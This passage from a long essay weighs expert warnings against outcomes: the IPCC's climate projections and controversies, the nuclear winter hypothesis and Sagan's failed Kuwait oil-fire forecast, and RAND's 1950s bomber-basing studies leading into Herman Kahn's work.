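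The IPCC's working methods, which several proposals for AI panels have since borrowed, took their present form in the early 1990s. Hundreds of scientists, unpaid by the panel, assess the published research and respond to two rounds of review. Delegates from the member governments, now 195, then approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line, with the authors present to keep the wording consistent with the underlying chapters. The delegates do not approve the chapters line by line.

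The number of authors adds less to the panel's credibility than it seems to, because they all read much the same literature and debate until they agree on a common text. Goldman's point about experts who follow one another applies here. The governments' approval is a different kind of evidence, and it is stronger when it goes against their interests, as when delegates from Saudi Arabia, whose economy depends largely on oil, accept a sentence saying that fossil fuels are warming the planet.

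However, a government that cannot refute a sentence may still get it softened or left out. A warning that survives line-by-line approval therefore deserves considerable weight, but little can be inferred from the absence of one.

Approval also gave governments a stake in the result. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, said that the panel, because it was intergovernmental, had educated many officials about the problem and made them more ready to negotiate. The IPCC gained this influence before anyone could have checked its forecasts, since it had published its first report only in 1990.

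### Checking the forecasts

In that report, the IPCC projected that if emissions followed a "business as usual" path, the world would warm by about 0.3°C a decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5. The world has since warmed by about 0.2°C a decade. Taken only as a temperature forecast, the central figure was about 50% too high.

David Frame and Dáithí Stone examined the projection at its halfway point in *Assessment of the first consensus prediction on climate change* (2012). The panel had expected between 0.7°C and 1.5°C of warming from 1990 to 2030, which implies 0.35°C to 0.75°C by 2010. Observed warming was just under 0.4°C. Frame and Stone judged the prediction accurate, although the observed warming was near the bottom of the range. They found this remarkable because the 1990 projection had left out several influences on temperature, which turned out to matter less over twenty years than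 greenhouse gases did.

*Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) reports a broader test, which compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with what happened afterwards. A climate projection combines an estimate of future emissions with an estimate of how strongly the climate will respond. Climate models supply only the estimate of the response, so the team tested that separately. To do this they used *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre.

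Suppose a model projected warming of 0.3°C a decade on the assumption that forcing would grow by 0.6 watts per square metre a decade. If forcing actually grew by 0.4 and the world warmed by 0.2°C, the temperature forecast was 50% too high. But the model correctly predicted the warming per watt, since 0.3/0.6 and 0.2/0.4 both equal 0.5°C, so the error came entirely from overestimating the forcing from emissions.

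Ten of the 17 projections matched observed temperatures without the correction, and 14 matched with it. The correction seems fair, even though one made after the event can rescue a failed forecast, because the original papers had stated their emissions assumptions, the team treated all 17 projections alike, and three still failed. But the correction limits what the record covers. A government that wants to know how warm 2060 will be also needs a forecast of emissions, which depend on politics, technology and economic growth, and physicists have no special record of predicting those.

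Emissions were lower than in the 1990 scenario partly because governments phased out CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases as well as a threat to ozone, more completely than the scenario assumed. The success of the ozone warning thus made the climate warning look exaggerated, a small case of the prevention paradox.

One of the study's authors concluded on RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, that current models are probably right "for mostly the right reasons". The strongest evidence for this comes from the oldest projections. In the early 1970s the world had recently been cooling slightly, so a forecast of steady warming could easily have failed. By 1990 someone with no knowledge of physics could have forecast quite well by extending the trend of the previous two decades. Global average temperature is also one of the easier quantities to project, because local errors tend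 to cancel out.

The record on sea level is more uneven. In 1990 the panel expected sea level to rise about 20 cm by 2030, but it has risen more slowly. The second report's projections were more accurate. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a comparison of them with thirty years of satellite data. The panel's most likely figure was 8 cm and the satellites measured 9 cm, according to heise online's *Climate change*. But the panel had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 cm, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by about 1 cm. Its accuracy was partly luck, because these errors partly cancelled out. *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (2012), by Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues, showed that the panel's central projections in the 2000s were clearly too low.

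| IPCC report | What it projected | Projection | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Warming per decade | 0.3°C (0.2 to 0.5) | About 0.2°C |
| 1990 | Sea-level rise per decade, to 2030 | About 5 cm | About 3.4 cm since 1993 |
| Mid-1990s | Total sea-level rise over about 30 years | 8 cm | 9 cm |
| 2001 and 2007 | Sea-level rise per decade, 1993 to 2011 | 2.0 cm | 3.2 cm |

The panel therefore has a good record on average temperature and a fair one on sea level, though it has been persistently weak on ice sheets. Its record is much thinner on the effects people fear most, such as failed harvests, mass migration and abrupt changes in ocean currents. Those warnings rely partly on the same models, so some reliability should carry over, but each warning also depends on claims about crops, economies or ice that checking the temperature projections does not test.

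### Two disputes over error

The panel's critics have focused more on its conduct than on these figures. In its 1995 report, the IPCC concluded for the first time that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". After governments had approved the summary, Ben Santer, the relevant chapter's lead author, revised the chapter to make it consistent with the summary and to respond to late comments. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, alleged in the *Wall Street Journal* that the authors had corrupted peer review. The panel's leaders replied that its rules required such revisions.

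Seitz attacked the procedure at a time when nobody could settle the claim itself, which has since held up. The American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* (2026) describes each successive report as more unequivocal than the last, and by 2021 the panel called human influence on warming unequivocal. Anyone who followed the argument in 1996 could have learned from this which side had judged the evidence better, but there is little sign that many of Seitz's supporters did.

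The second dispute involved a real mistake. In its 2007 volume on the impacts of warming, the panel stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciers of that size could not melt so fast. The date came from a campaign group's report, which relied on a magazine article, and it stayed in the volume even though reviewers had questioned it. When the Indian government published a paper doubting the claim, Rajendra Pachauri, the panel's chair, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010. By then hackers had released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, which critics read as evidence of manipulated data. Several inquiries found no manipulation.

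The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, to review the panel's procedures. In August 2010 the Council judged the assessment process a success overall but criticised its management, its openness and its handling of reviewers' comments. It also found that some high-confidence statements in the impacts volume had little evidence behind them. The panel created an executive committee and adopted clearer rules for correcting errors.

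The glacier claim had appeared in a chapter but not in the summary that governments approved line by line. It was a weakly sourced statement about impacts, and the forecasts of average temperature did not depend on it. A careful reader would have trusted the panel's statements about regional impacts less and its temperature projections about as much as before. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2013) found that the affair did reduce Americans' trust in climate scientists, but mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values, who already had reasons to dislike the message.

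### Did accurate forecasts persuade opponents?

Republicans and Democrats moved further apart on climate change as the evidence came in, the opposite of what we would expect if a good record won over sceptics. *A Widening Gap* (2008), by Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright, compares the parties using Gallup polls. In 1997, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the figures were 76% and 42%. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of liberal Democrats said they trusted climate scientists a lot to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change, compared with 15% of conservative Republicans.

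American policy shows the same pattern over a longer period. Reagan was the first head of state to endorse the Montreal Protocol, which the Senate approved unanimously. George H. W. Bush, another Republican, took the country into the UN climate convention in 1992, again with the Senate's consent. At that time scientists had a plausible theory and hardly any forecasts old enough to check. Republican support fell over the following decades, as the forecasts came true. It probably fell because the cost of acting became clearer, affected industries campaigned against action, and the parties sorted themselves into opposing camps. The accuracy of the forecasts presumably didn't cause the decline, but it wasn't enough to prevent it.

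Accurate forecasts may still have influenced undecided people and governments with no strong interest either way, but this is harder to establish than the panel's admirers suggest. Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist, in *Part V* of De Pryck and Hulme's *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2022), call the familiar account of the panel's political influence far too simple. That account links the first report to the 1992 convention, the second to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the fourth to the target of limiting warming to 2°C, and the fifth to the Paris Agreement of 2015. Lidskog and Sundqvist cite Kari De Pryck's argument that people have claimed these causal links rather than shown them. The dates support her in at least one case, since European Union ministers had adopted the 2°C limit in 1996, eleven years before the fourth report.

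In the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, influence ran in both directions between governments and the panel. Governments had written the 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement and then asked the panel what it would involve. Few researchers had studied the question, so the panel had relatively little to assess. It concluded that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030, and most of the routes it described relied on removing carbon from the air with methods untested on a large scale. Lidskog and Sundqvist argue that the panel, which describes itself as policy-neutral, came close to recommending policies when it chose which routes to present.

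The report attracted a great deal of attention. The activist Greta Thunberg submitted it to the US Congress in place of a statement of her own. Campaigners and journalists turned the 2030 figure into a claim that the world had twelve years left to save itself. The report described no sudden threshold in 2030, but critics will probably count the date as a failed prediction when it passes. At the UN climate conference in December 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the meeting "welcome" the report, two months after governments had approved its summary line by line. Emissions did not begin the steep decline the report described.

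So the panel has influenced what people discuss and has regular access to negotiators, but its effect on emissions is uncertain. The best evidence that it matters may be the attempts to obstruct it. Lidskog and Sundqvist mention an older argument that industry would not have paid lobby groups to search the reports for weaknesses if the reports had no effect. Governments have recently provided another example of obstruction.

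### The panel and the United States in 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), ordering US withdrawal from 66 bodies, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. According to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026), the administration said that many of them promoted "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs" in conflict with US sovereignty. The administration was objecting to what governments might do with the science, and it did not argue in its stated reasons that the panel's forecasts had failed. Harvey and Schonhardt (2026), in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*, also connect the decision to the president's own views about warming.

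A country can stop participating in the IPCC but cannot formally resign, since any member of the UN or WMO may take part. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal explains that the United States had already stopped participating. In March 2025 it missed a plenary session for the first time since 1988, and it missed the next in October. It nominated no authors for the seventh round of reports and paid nothing in 2025, though it had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history. American scientists still take part, nominated by universities and other organisations. Fifty-five authors have posts at US institutions, and charities have helped to pay for their travel.

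The remaining members have had trouble agreeing without the United States. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the panel's October meeting in Addis Ababa reports that governments failed for the sixth time to set a timetable for the next reports. Many want all three main volumes ready for 2028, when countries will review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions to appear later. Some of them may have good reasons, but two years of argument over the date suggests that governments expect people to pay attention to the reports.

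The meeting also left the panel without a budget. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), governments agreed a budget for 2027 at a resumed session that ended on 4 December, but put off talks on the timetable until March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the panel's group on physical science, said that work could continue "but under very difficult conditions". The founders gave governments control of the panel so that governments would believe it, but that control also allows a few of them to delay its work while accepting its findings.

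### Ice sheets and the charge of excessive caution

The collapse of part of the Greenland or Antarctic ice sheet is among the largest and least certain dangers the panel assesses. In 2007 the panel projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. It left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice towards the sea because it thought the research was too immature to support a number. It explained this in the text, but many readers saw only the range.

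The IPCC handled the problem differently in its 2021 report. It gave a "likely" range for sea level rise of 63 cm to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. It added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, because of poorly understood ice-sheet processes. *Global mean sea level rise relative to 1900*, an IPCC graph from the same round of reports, shows this possibility as a separate dashed curve, with a note that it includes "low-likelihood, high-impact" processes and that confidence in the projections is low.

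This is a sensible way to present a speculative claim next to well-tested ones. Readers can see that the main projection and the dashed curve rest on different evidence, and the main projection will not have failed if the ice sheets prove stable. But a planner who builds a sea wall for the top of the likely range may still face about a one in six chance of a higher sea. The dashed curve has no probability attached, so the planner cannot use it to work out how much height to add for a collapse.

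Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues accuse climate scientists of habitual understatement in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013). They point to several changes that outpaced the panel's projections, including sea level rise in the 2000s, and examine how scientists treated the West Antarctic ice sheet and ozone loss over the Arctic. They attribute the pattern to scientific norms of restraint and scepticism, which make a dramatic result seem suspect. The British team that hesitated over the ozone hole fits this description. Fear of looking alarmist, as in Morris's model, would also lead scientists to understate.

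Forecasters with no bias toward low estimates would miss in both directions about equally often. The panel's errors don't all fall on the low side. It overestimated sea-level rise in 1990, and its Himalayan claim was far too alarming. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge some overestimates, and a later finding that the mid-1990s sea-level projection was nearly right also weakens the general charge. The charge is much stronger for ice sheets, because the panel underestimated their contribution in the 1990s and then left the most dangerous part of it out of its headline range in 2007.

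Defenders of the panel reply that caution protects its authority. Opponents will find it hard to dismiss a sentence as the work of activists if 195 governments have agreed to it, and one exposed exaggeration can do more harm than many understatements. The glacier affair supports the point about exaggeration. Benedick made the same argument from experience when he told the Senate that some environmental groups had exaggerated the case for global warming after the hot summer of 1988. He said this provoked a reaction from industry, and the public became apathetic when the predicted disasters did not soon appear.

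His comparison is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of restraint because ozone and climate differed in so many other ways. Caution did not keep the United States in the panel, and a modest estimate of sea-level rise gives opponents of climate policy as such no reason to change their minds. Caution probably does more to keep the remaining governments in the panel, several of which sell oil or coal. But their agreement comes with less information about the worst outcomes, and this does the most harm to countries with low coastlines.

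## Nuclear winter and the Kuwait oil fires

*Nuclear winter* is the hypothesis that smoke from a nuclear war would darken and chill much of the planet. The scientists who proposed it were far less cautious in public than the IPCC. They announced it in 1983, before their paper was published, and the best known of them used it to argue for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. In 1991 two of the same scientists warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could ruin harvests in Asia. Others could check that forecast within a year, and it turned out to be wrong.

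### From volcanoes to burning cities

The idea of nuclear winter began with Paul Crutzen, a chemist known for his work on how nitrogen oxides control the ozone layer. In 1982 the editors of the Swedish journal *Ambio* asked him to cover the atmosphere for a planned issue on nuclear war. Brian Martin's *Nuclear winter* (1988) connects that project with the revival of the peace movement. Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from forest fires alone could cut midday summer sunlight by half or more across much of the northern hemisphere.

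In *Nuclear winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions* (1983), Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan added burning cities to the calculation. They argued that nuclear explosions would ignite cities, fuel stores and forests, producing huge amounts of soot, which absorbs sunlight. The hottest fires would push some of the smoke into the stratosphere. Smoke that stopped just below it could still rise into it by *self-lofting*, in which sunlight heats the soot, the soot warms the air around it, and the warm air rises. Because rain does not wash smoke out of the stratosphere, the smoke would stay up for months and spread around the globe, shading and cooling the land below.

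Their main scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons (the energy of five billion tonnes of TNT). According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), they estimated that such a war would produce about 225 million tonnes of smoke, inject roughly 5% of it directly into the stratosphere, and cool continental interiors by up to 35°C.

The team had a track record on part of this argument. Sagan and Pollack had studied how a global dust storm on Mars in 1971 warmed the air and cooled the ground. With Toon, they then calculated the cooling that large volcanic eruptions should cause on Earth. Their estimates were generally a fraction of a degree, and Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, reported that these estimates agreed well with measurements. The nuclear war paper used the same volcano models.

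But an eruption throws its particles into the stratosphere by its own force. The team's success with volcanoes was good evidence that it could calculate what particles do there, though it was almost no evidence about how much soot a burning city makes or how high the smoke goes.

### Publicity and criticism

Sagan's article appeared in October 1983 in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, and a public conference in Washington followed. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a sceptical account, points out that the scientific paper did not come out until 23 December. It also quotes a member of the publicity campaign who thought the US invasion of Grenada had helped, because reporters who could not cover the fighting needed another story. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) called for cutting the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size, and cited the *Science* paper as still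 in press.

The physicist Edward Teller of Lawrence Livermore, which designs American nuclear weapons, called Sagan a "propagandizer". *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that Teller did not directly deny that the climate might cool, but argued that there were too many uncertainties to know. His laboratory stood to gain from the arms build-up that Sagan opposed, but he had a point. The original model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, and its creators acknowledged, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, that it predicted short-term and local effects poorly.

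Later studies still projected cooling, but less of it. In 1985 the US National Research Council projected a drop of 10°C to 20°C, with a wide range of smoke estimates, from 20 million to 650 million tonnes. Livermore scientists had reached a similar conclusion in an internal study in 1983, which the US government released recently. According to a summary on Portside (2024), they expected a full-scale war to cut sunlight in the northern hemisphere by 90% or more and cool the continents by up to 30°C. The finding is more credible because it was inconvenient for the laboratory, but the amount of smoke remained uncertain because nobody had measured a burning modern city.

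### What leaders made of it

The hypothesis reached the US government. The National Security Archive (2022) has published a February 1984 briefing in which the Defense Nuclear Agency warned of "atmospheric trauma", and President Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". In 1985 consultants told the Pentagon that moving city dwellers to the countryside might not improve their long-term chances of survival, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. In archive footage used by Retro Report, Reagan cites "a great many reputable scientists" for the view that nobody would win a nuclear war. But he had been saying since 1982, before Sagan's article, that nobody could win one.

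There is less evidence about Soviet leaders. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, a US intelligence assessment from December 1984 published by The Black Vault, said that their private views were "not known". Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that historians have been too quick to dismiss the hypothesis and that it influenced debate on both sides. He is probably right about debate, but it is much harder to credit nuclear winter with the arms reductions that followed, because the peace movement, a change of Soviet leadership and the end of the Cold War also contributed to them.

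### The Kuwait forecast

In January 1991, as the Gulf War began, Iraqi forces started setting fire to Kuwaiti oil wells. On 22 January Sagan said on the television programme *Nightline* that the fires' effects could resemble those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which led to crop failures and a "year without a summer". Zimmer (1992) reports in the magazine *Discover* that Sagan thought serious harm to South Asian farming "seems to be in the cards".

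Turco had scaled down the nuclear winter calculations to fit the oil fires, which would make less than 1% as much smoke as a full-scale nuclear war. He found that much of the smoke might rise by self-lofting to just below the stratosphere. Rain would eventually remove it, but the fires could burn for years and would keep replacing it. The danger was to the monsoon, which brings rain to farmers from India to Thailand. Each summer the Tibetan plateau heats up and the air above it rises, drawing in moist air from the ocean. Smoke that cooled the plateau by even a couple of degrees might weaken or stop that circulation.

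Other researchers disagreed before the outcome was known. Richard Small, at a Californian think tank, assumed less smoke and predicted that most of it would rise only about 3 km. British and German teams expected local cooling and no effect on the monsoon.

Retreating Iraqi troops ignited 610 wells and other oil installations. In May and June 1991, Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke led flights through the smoke in two research aircraft. *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (1992) reports that they found no smoke above about 6 km, while the stratosphere there begins at about 13 km. The fires produced about a twentieth of the soot in some worst-case predictions. The smoke was paler than expected, partly because salty water had come up with the oil. Its particles attracted water, so clouds and rain could remove them within days. The sun heated the plume quickly, which made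 it rise a little, but stable layers of air kept it from rising further.

The smoke plume absorbed 75% to 80% of the sunlight, and Zimmer reports that temperatures beneath it in Kuwait were at times about 11°C below normal. The monsoon still arrived, but rainfall in part of northern India was 60% below normal. One later simulation suggested that smoke particles might have made clouds drop their rain too early, further south. Sagan and Turco had described a different mechanism, and nobody established that this one occurred. Firefighters put out the last well in November, much sooner than early estimates of up to three years.

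### What the oil fires tested

Zimmer wrote that people might now wonder whether to listen to such forecasters about other disasters, including global warming. A critic could go further and conclude that the nuclear winter prediction was wrong too, since the same people had made it with the same methods. Whether that follows depends on which steps of the nuclear winter argument the fires tested.

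| Step in the nuclear winter argument | What happened in Kuwait |
|---|---|
| Explosions set cities on fire | Not tested |
| The fires make large amounts of soot | Oil made less than assumed; buildings not tested |
| Smoke reaches the stratosphere | It did not, from separate well fires under stable air |
| Smoke stays in the stratosphere for months or years | Not tested, because none got there |
| Smoke blocks sunlight and cools the ground | Confirmed locally |
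| Cooling destroys harvests far away | Not tested |

The soot measurements counted against the hypothesis, but only modestly. Nuclear winter researchers had assumed that about 6% of burned oil becomes soot, and that oil products would supply 34% of all the soot in a nuclear war. Hobbs and Radke thought that burning pools of oil were a better guide to wartime fires than burning wells, and two burning pools in Kuwait turned 1.6% and 2.8% of their oil into soot. Using the average of these figures instead of 6% would lower the estimated total soot by about a fifth. However, the main plume was slightly darker than the smoke researchers had assumed for burning cities, which partly favours the hypothesis.

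The height of the smoke matters more, but a row of burning wells is a poor model of a city-wide *firestorm*, in which many fires merge and drive a powerful column of air upwards. Smoke from the Hamburg firestorm of 1943 rose an estimated 9 to 12 km. Suppose, then, that the smoke over Kuwait was 80% likely to stay low if the nuclear winter hypothesis was right and 95% likely if it was wrong. Someone who gave the hypothesis a 50% chance beforehand should have lowered that to about 46% afterwards.

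The failed forecast counted more against the forecasters than against the hypothesis. Small and the European teams came closer to what happened, so the mistake was avoidable, and Sagan had described the frightening outcome on television with few of the qualifications. Turco complained that on television "all the contingencies get dropped out". He was right, but scientists who know this can word their claims more carefully. Unlike the students in the road-salting experiment, most of Sagan's viewers had only one checkable forecast to judge him by. They could reasonably trust his group less about how high smoke rises while still trusting its work on what particles do in the stratosphere.

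It is hard to say how much the episode damaged nuclear winter's standing. Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes attention and research as largely dying down after the 1980s, and the Soviet Union collapsed in the same year as the fires. Interest would probably have faded even if Sagan had not appeared on television.

### Wildfires and smaller wars

Research revived in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and colleagues studied a regional war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They estimated that it could put up to 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. That much soot would lower the average global temperature by up to 1.25°C and reduce rainfall by about 10%, and the cooling would last roughly a decade.

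In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated a similar war with a detailed model of the fires. Only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 km, and the effect on climate was too small to distinguish from natural variation. But when they put the full 5 million tonnes into their climate model, temperatures fell by as much as 2°C. So the two groups roughly agree about what soot does in the stratosphere but differ more than twentyfold on how much gets there, which is what the Kuwait forecast got wrong. Part of the gap may come from their assumptions about fuel, since Toon's group chose densely populated city centres and Reisner's used fuel data from an American suburb.

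Large wildfires have since provided a better test of self-lofting than Kuwait did. Smoke from Canadian fires in 2017 rose from about 11 km to 23 km over two months, according to Courthouse News. The National Academies report that Australian smoke climbed from 14 km to 30 km in early 2020. They estimate that about 28% of the Australian smoke reached the stratosphere, with a margin of error almost as large as the estimate. So self-lofting works on a large scale, but soot made up only about 2% of the smoke in both cases. The proportion for a burning city is unknown, and some simulations of nuclear war have assumed that stratospheric smoke is pure soot, which would rise faster and stay up longer.

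Ross finds that the scientists still divide largely by employer. Those at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, and those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He stresses the laboratories' interest in keeping nuclear weapons usable. But many of the university researchers believe their results weaken the case for striking first, and they may want that to be true. An outsider can't tell from these interests alone who is right about the smoke.

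At the request of the US Congress, a National Academies committee reviewed the evidence and reported in June 2025. It did no modelling of its own and mostly avoided choosing between the rival studies, but it criticised earlier work for assuming wars with tens of thousands of large warheads. For future research, it proposed scenarios ranging from a single detonation to 2,000 warheads. The committee found the greatest uncertainties in the first step of the argument, the fires and their emissions, and in the last, how societies would respond. Its main recommendation was that several research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists have long done.

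The United Nations is making its own assessment. An earlier UN study was accepted without dissent in 1988, and Malone, in *Nuclear Winter*, thought this had resolved the political issue. In December 2024 the General Assembly created a new Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War and instructed it to operate free from political influence. At the panel's first meeting, in September 2025, its co-deputy chair Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters that the panel hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). His experience gives him every right to that view, but announcing the conclusion before the study is done will make it easier for nuclear states to dismiss the report. The panel consulted governments and experts in New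 York in April 2026, had a session scheduled in Geneva in September, and is due to report in 2027.

It will have to work without some of the most useful data. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for a lecture Toon was due to give in October 2026, states that no US federal agency has set up a research programme in response to the National Academies' report, and that nobody has yet measured the smoke from burning buildings.

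## RAND: from air bases to nuclear war to AI

Decades before anyone calculated how burning cities would affect the climate, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, were estimating how many people a nuclear war would kill and how soon the survivors could rebuild. RAND had earned much of its reputation on the more practical problem of where the US Air Force should keep its bombers. It began in 1946 as a project inside Douglas Aircraft, because military leaders wanted to keep using the civilian scientists who had helped them during the Second World War. According to *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), an anniversary volume by RAND's own staff, the founders promised researchers ready access to decision-makers and wide freedom to choose their subjects.

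### Where to put the bombers

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help it choose overseas bases for its new jets. The main bomber, the B-47, could strike targets up to only about 1,750 nautical miles from its base without refuelling, while the Soviet industrial heartland was 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from American bases. The Air Force planned to keep most of the bombers at home in peacetime and send them overseas when war began. Its planners wanted the best positions for an American attack and assumed they would have enough warning to launch it before Soviet bombs fell.

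A team led by Albert Wohlstetter, who had worked on quality control in industry, also asked how many bombers would survive if the Soviet Union struck first. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) considered each base's distance from its targets, good entry points into Soviet defences, its supplies and the airfields of the bombers that might attack it. It then compared how much it would cost to destroy the same targets under each of four basing arrangements.

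| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Bombers on overseas bases near the Soviet Union | Moderate cost under a light Soviet attack, very high cost under a heavy one |
| Bombers on overseas bases further back | Worst overall: long flights, and still easy to destroy on the ground |
| Bombers on US bases, refuelled in the air | Safer, but about 3.2 times the cost of refuelling on the ground |
| Bombers on US bases, refuelled on the ground overseas | Cheapest and most flexible |

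Air refuelling was expensive because it required tankers. Using them to attack targets 3,600 miles away cost three times as much as attacking targets within the B-47's own range, and at 5,200 miles it cost ten times as much. Refuelling on the ground at a base added only about 15% to the three-year cost of a wing of bombers. A bomber would spend two or three hours at a refuelling base near Soviet territory, so an attacker would probably find no bombers there.

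The bases at home needed protection too. The team estimated that a single surprise raid using 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers. If the crews had enough warning to fly the aircraft away, the loss would fall below 20%. In a force of about 1,600, roughly 320 aircraft would survive without warning and roughly 1,280 with it.

Engineers could check much of this, including the range of the aircraft, the price of a tanker and the time a crew needed to take off. But nobody could verify how many bombs the Soviet Union would have in 1956, how well its pilots would perform or whether its leaders would order such a raid. The team admitted it had "no reliable knowledge" of future Soviet capabilities.

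The study accounted for uncertainty about Soviet strength by repeating the calculation with different numbers. Refuelling on the ground came out best whether the Soviet Union committed 30 bombs and 200 bombers to the attack or 120 bombs and 400 bombers. The Air Force could therefore accept the recommendation without trusting any single estimate of Soviet strength, although it still had to think a surprise attack likely enough to be worth preparing for.

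The advice also had a time limit. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against long-range missiles that arrived with essentially no warning.

### What the Air Force changed

In a 1985 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Wohlstetter said that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, had put the main recommendation into its war plan in October 1953. The Air Force's senior officers endorsed it the next month, and SAC tested it in exercises in 1954 and 1955. He put the saving at $9 billion. The British scientist Solly Zuckerman, who had advised wartime commanders, replied that "armchair strategists" had little influence on nuclear policy. The writer Thomas Powers, in the same exchange, thought their real influence was on defence secretaries who needed a public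 language for explaining nuclear weapons.

Wohlstetter has the stronger case on this study. Zuckerman admitted he had never heard of it before reading the book he was reviewing. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), written long before the quarrel, also describes extensive briefings and cites a September 1953 review by an Air Force committee.

But Wohlstetter was describing his own success, and some of his colleagues remembered more resistance. A contributor to RAND's anniversary volume writes that the Air Force resisted the recommendations and heeded them only later, when it moved its missiles into underground silos. According to the 1954 report, the official plan already contained many elements of the preferred system and was moving closer to it. The 1953 briefings may have caused some of that movement. RAND probably hastened a change that the Air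 Force already had some reason to make.

### From bombers to Soviet intentions

The 1956 study recommended some fifty further measures, costing about 5% of planned spending on SAC and its defence. It also claimed that a big but unprotected bomber force would give Soviet leaders a reason to strike first: "We would invite his attack." The reasoning is plausible, but no exercise could test what would tempt a Soviet leader. The study's evidence was an analogy with Pearl Harbor. Eleven days before that attack, American officers had judged that Japan would not take such a risk.

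The physicist Patrick Blackett, who had pioneered the scientific analysis of military operations in Britain, objected that American theorists planned against whatever the enemy was able to do, while expecting the enemy to rely on America's good intentions. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) similarly argues that American analysts projected their own preferences onto Soviet decision-makers and so repeatedly misjudged the threat. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the Air Force had feared. The surprise attack never came, but that is weak evidence about whether the warnings were right, because precautions may have prevented it (the prevention paradox).

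Wohlstetter took the argument to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which Air Force Magazine printed in 1959 with an introduction citing his years directing RAND's research on strategic air power. Later that year, a critic objected in *Overseas Bases in Unlimited War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) that American missiles on overseas bases would threaten the Soviet bloc and that an enemy would have to destroy them before attacking the United States. Wohlstetter replied that he considered overseas bases indispensable and had discussed only one of their uses. His claim was still fairly narrow, unlike those of his colleague Herman Kahn.

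### Kahn's calculations

Kahn, a physicist, used RAND's style of analysis to study what would happen if deterrence failed. According to the anniversary volume, the success of Wohlstetter's studies and the expertise gained from them helped RAND carry out and promote Kahn's work on civil defence. This is fairly direct evidence that one project's reputation carried over to another.

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn gave his purpose as "avoiding disaster and buying time". He argued that some nuclear wars would be much worse than others and that preparation could make a great difference. In the book's best-known table, the economy recovers in one year from a war that kills 2 million Americans and in a hundred years from a war that kills 160 million.

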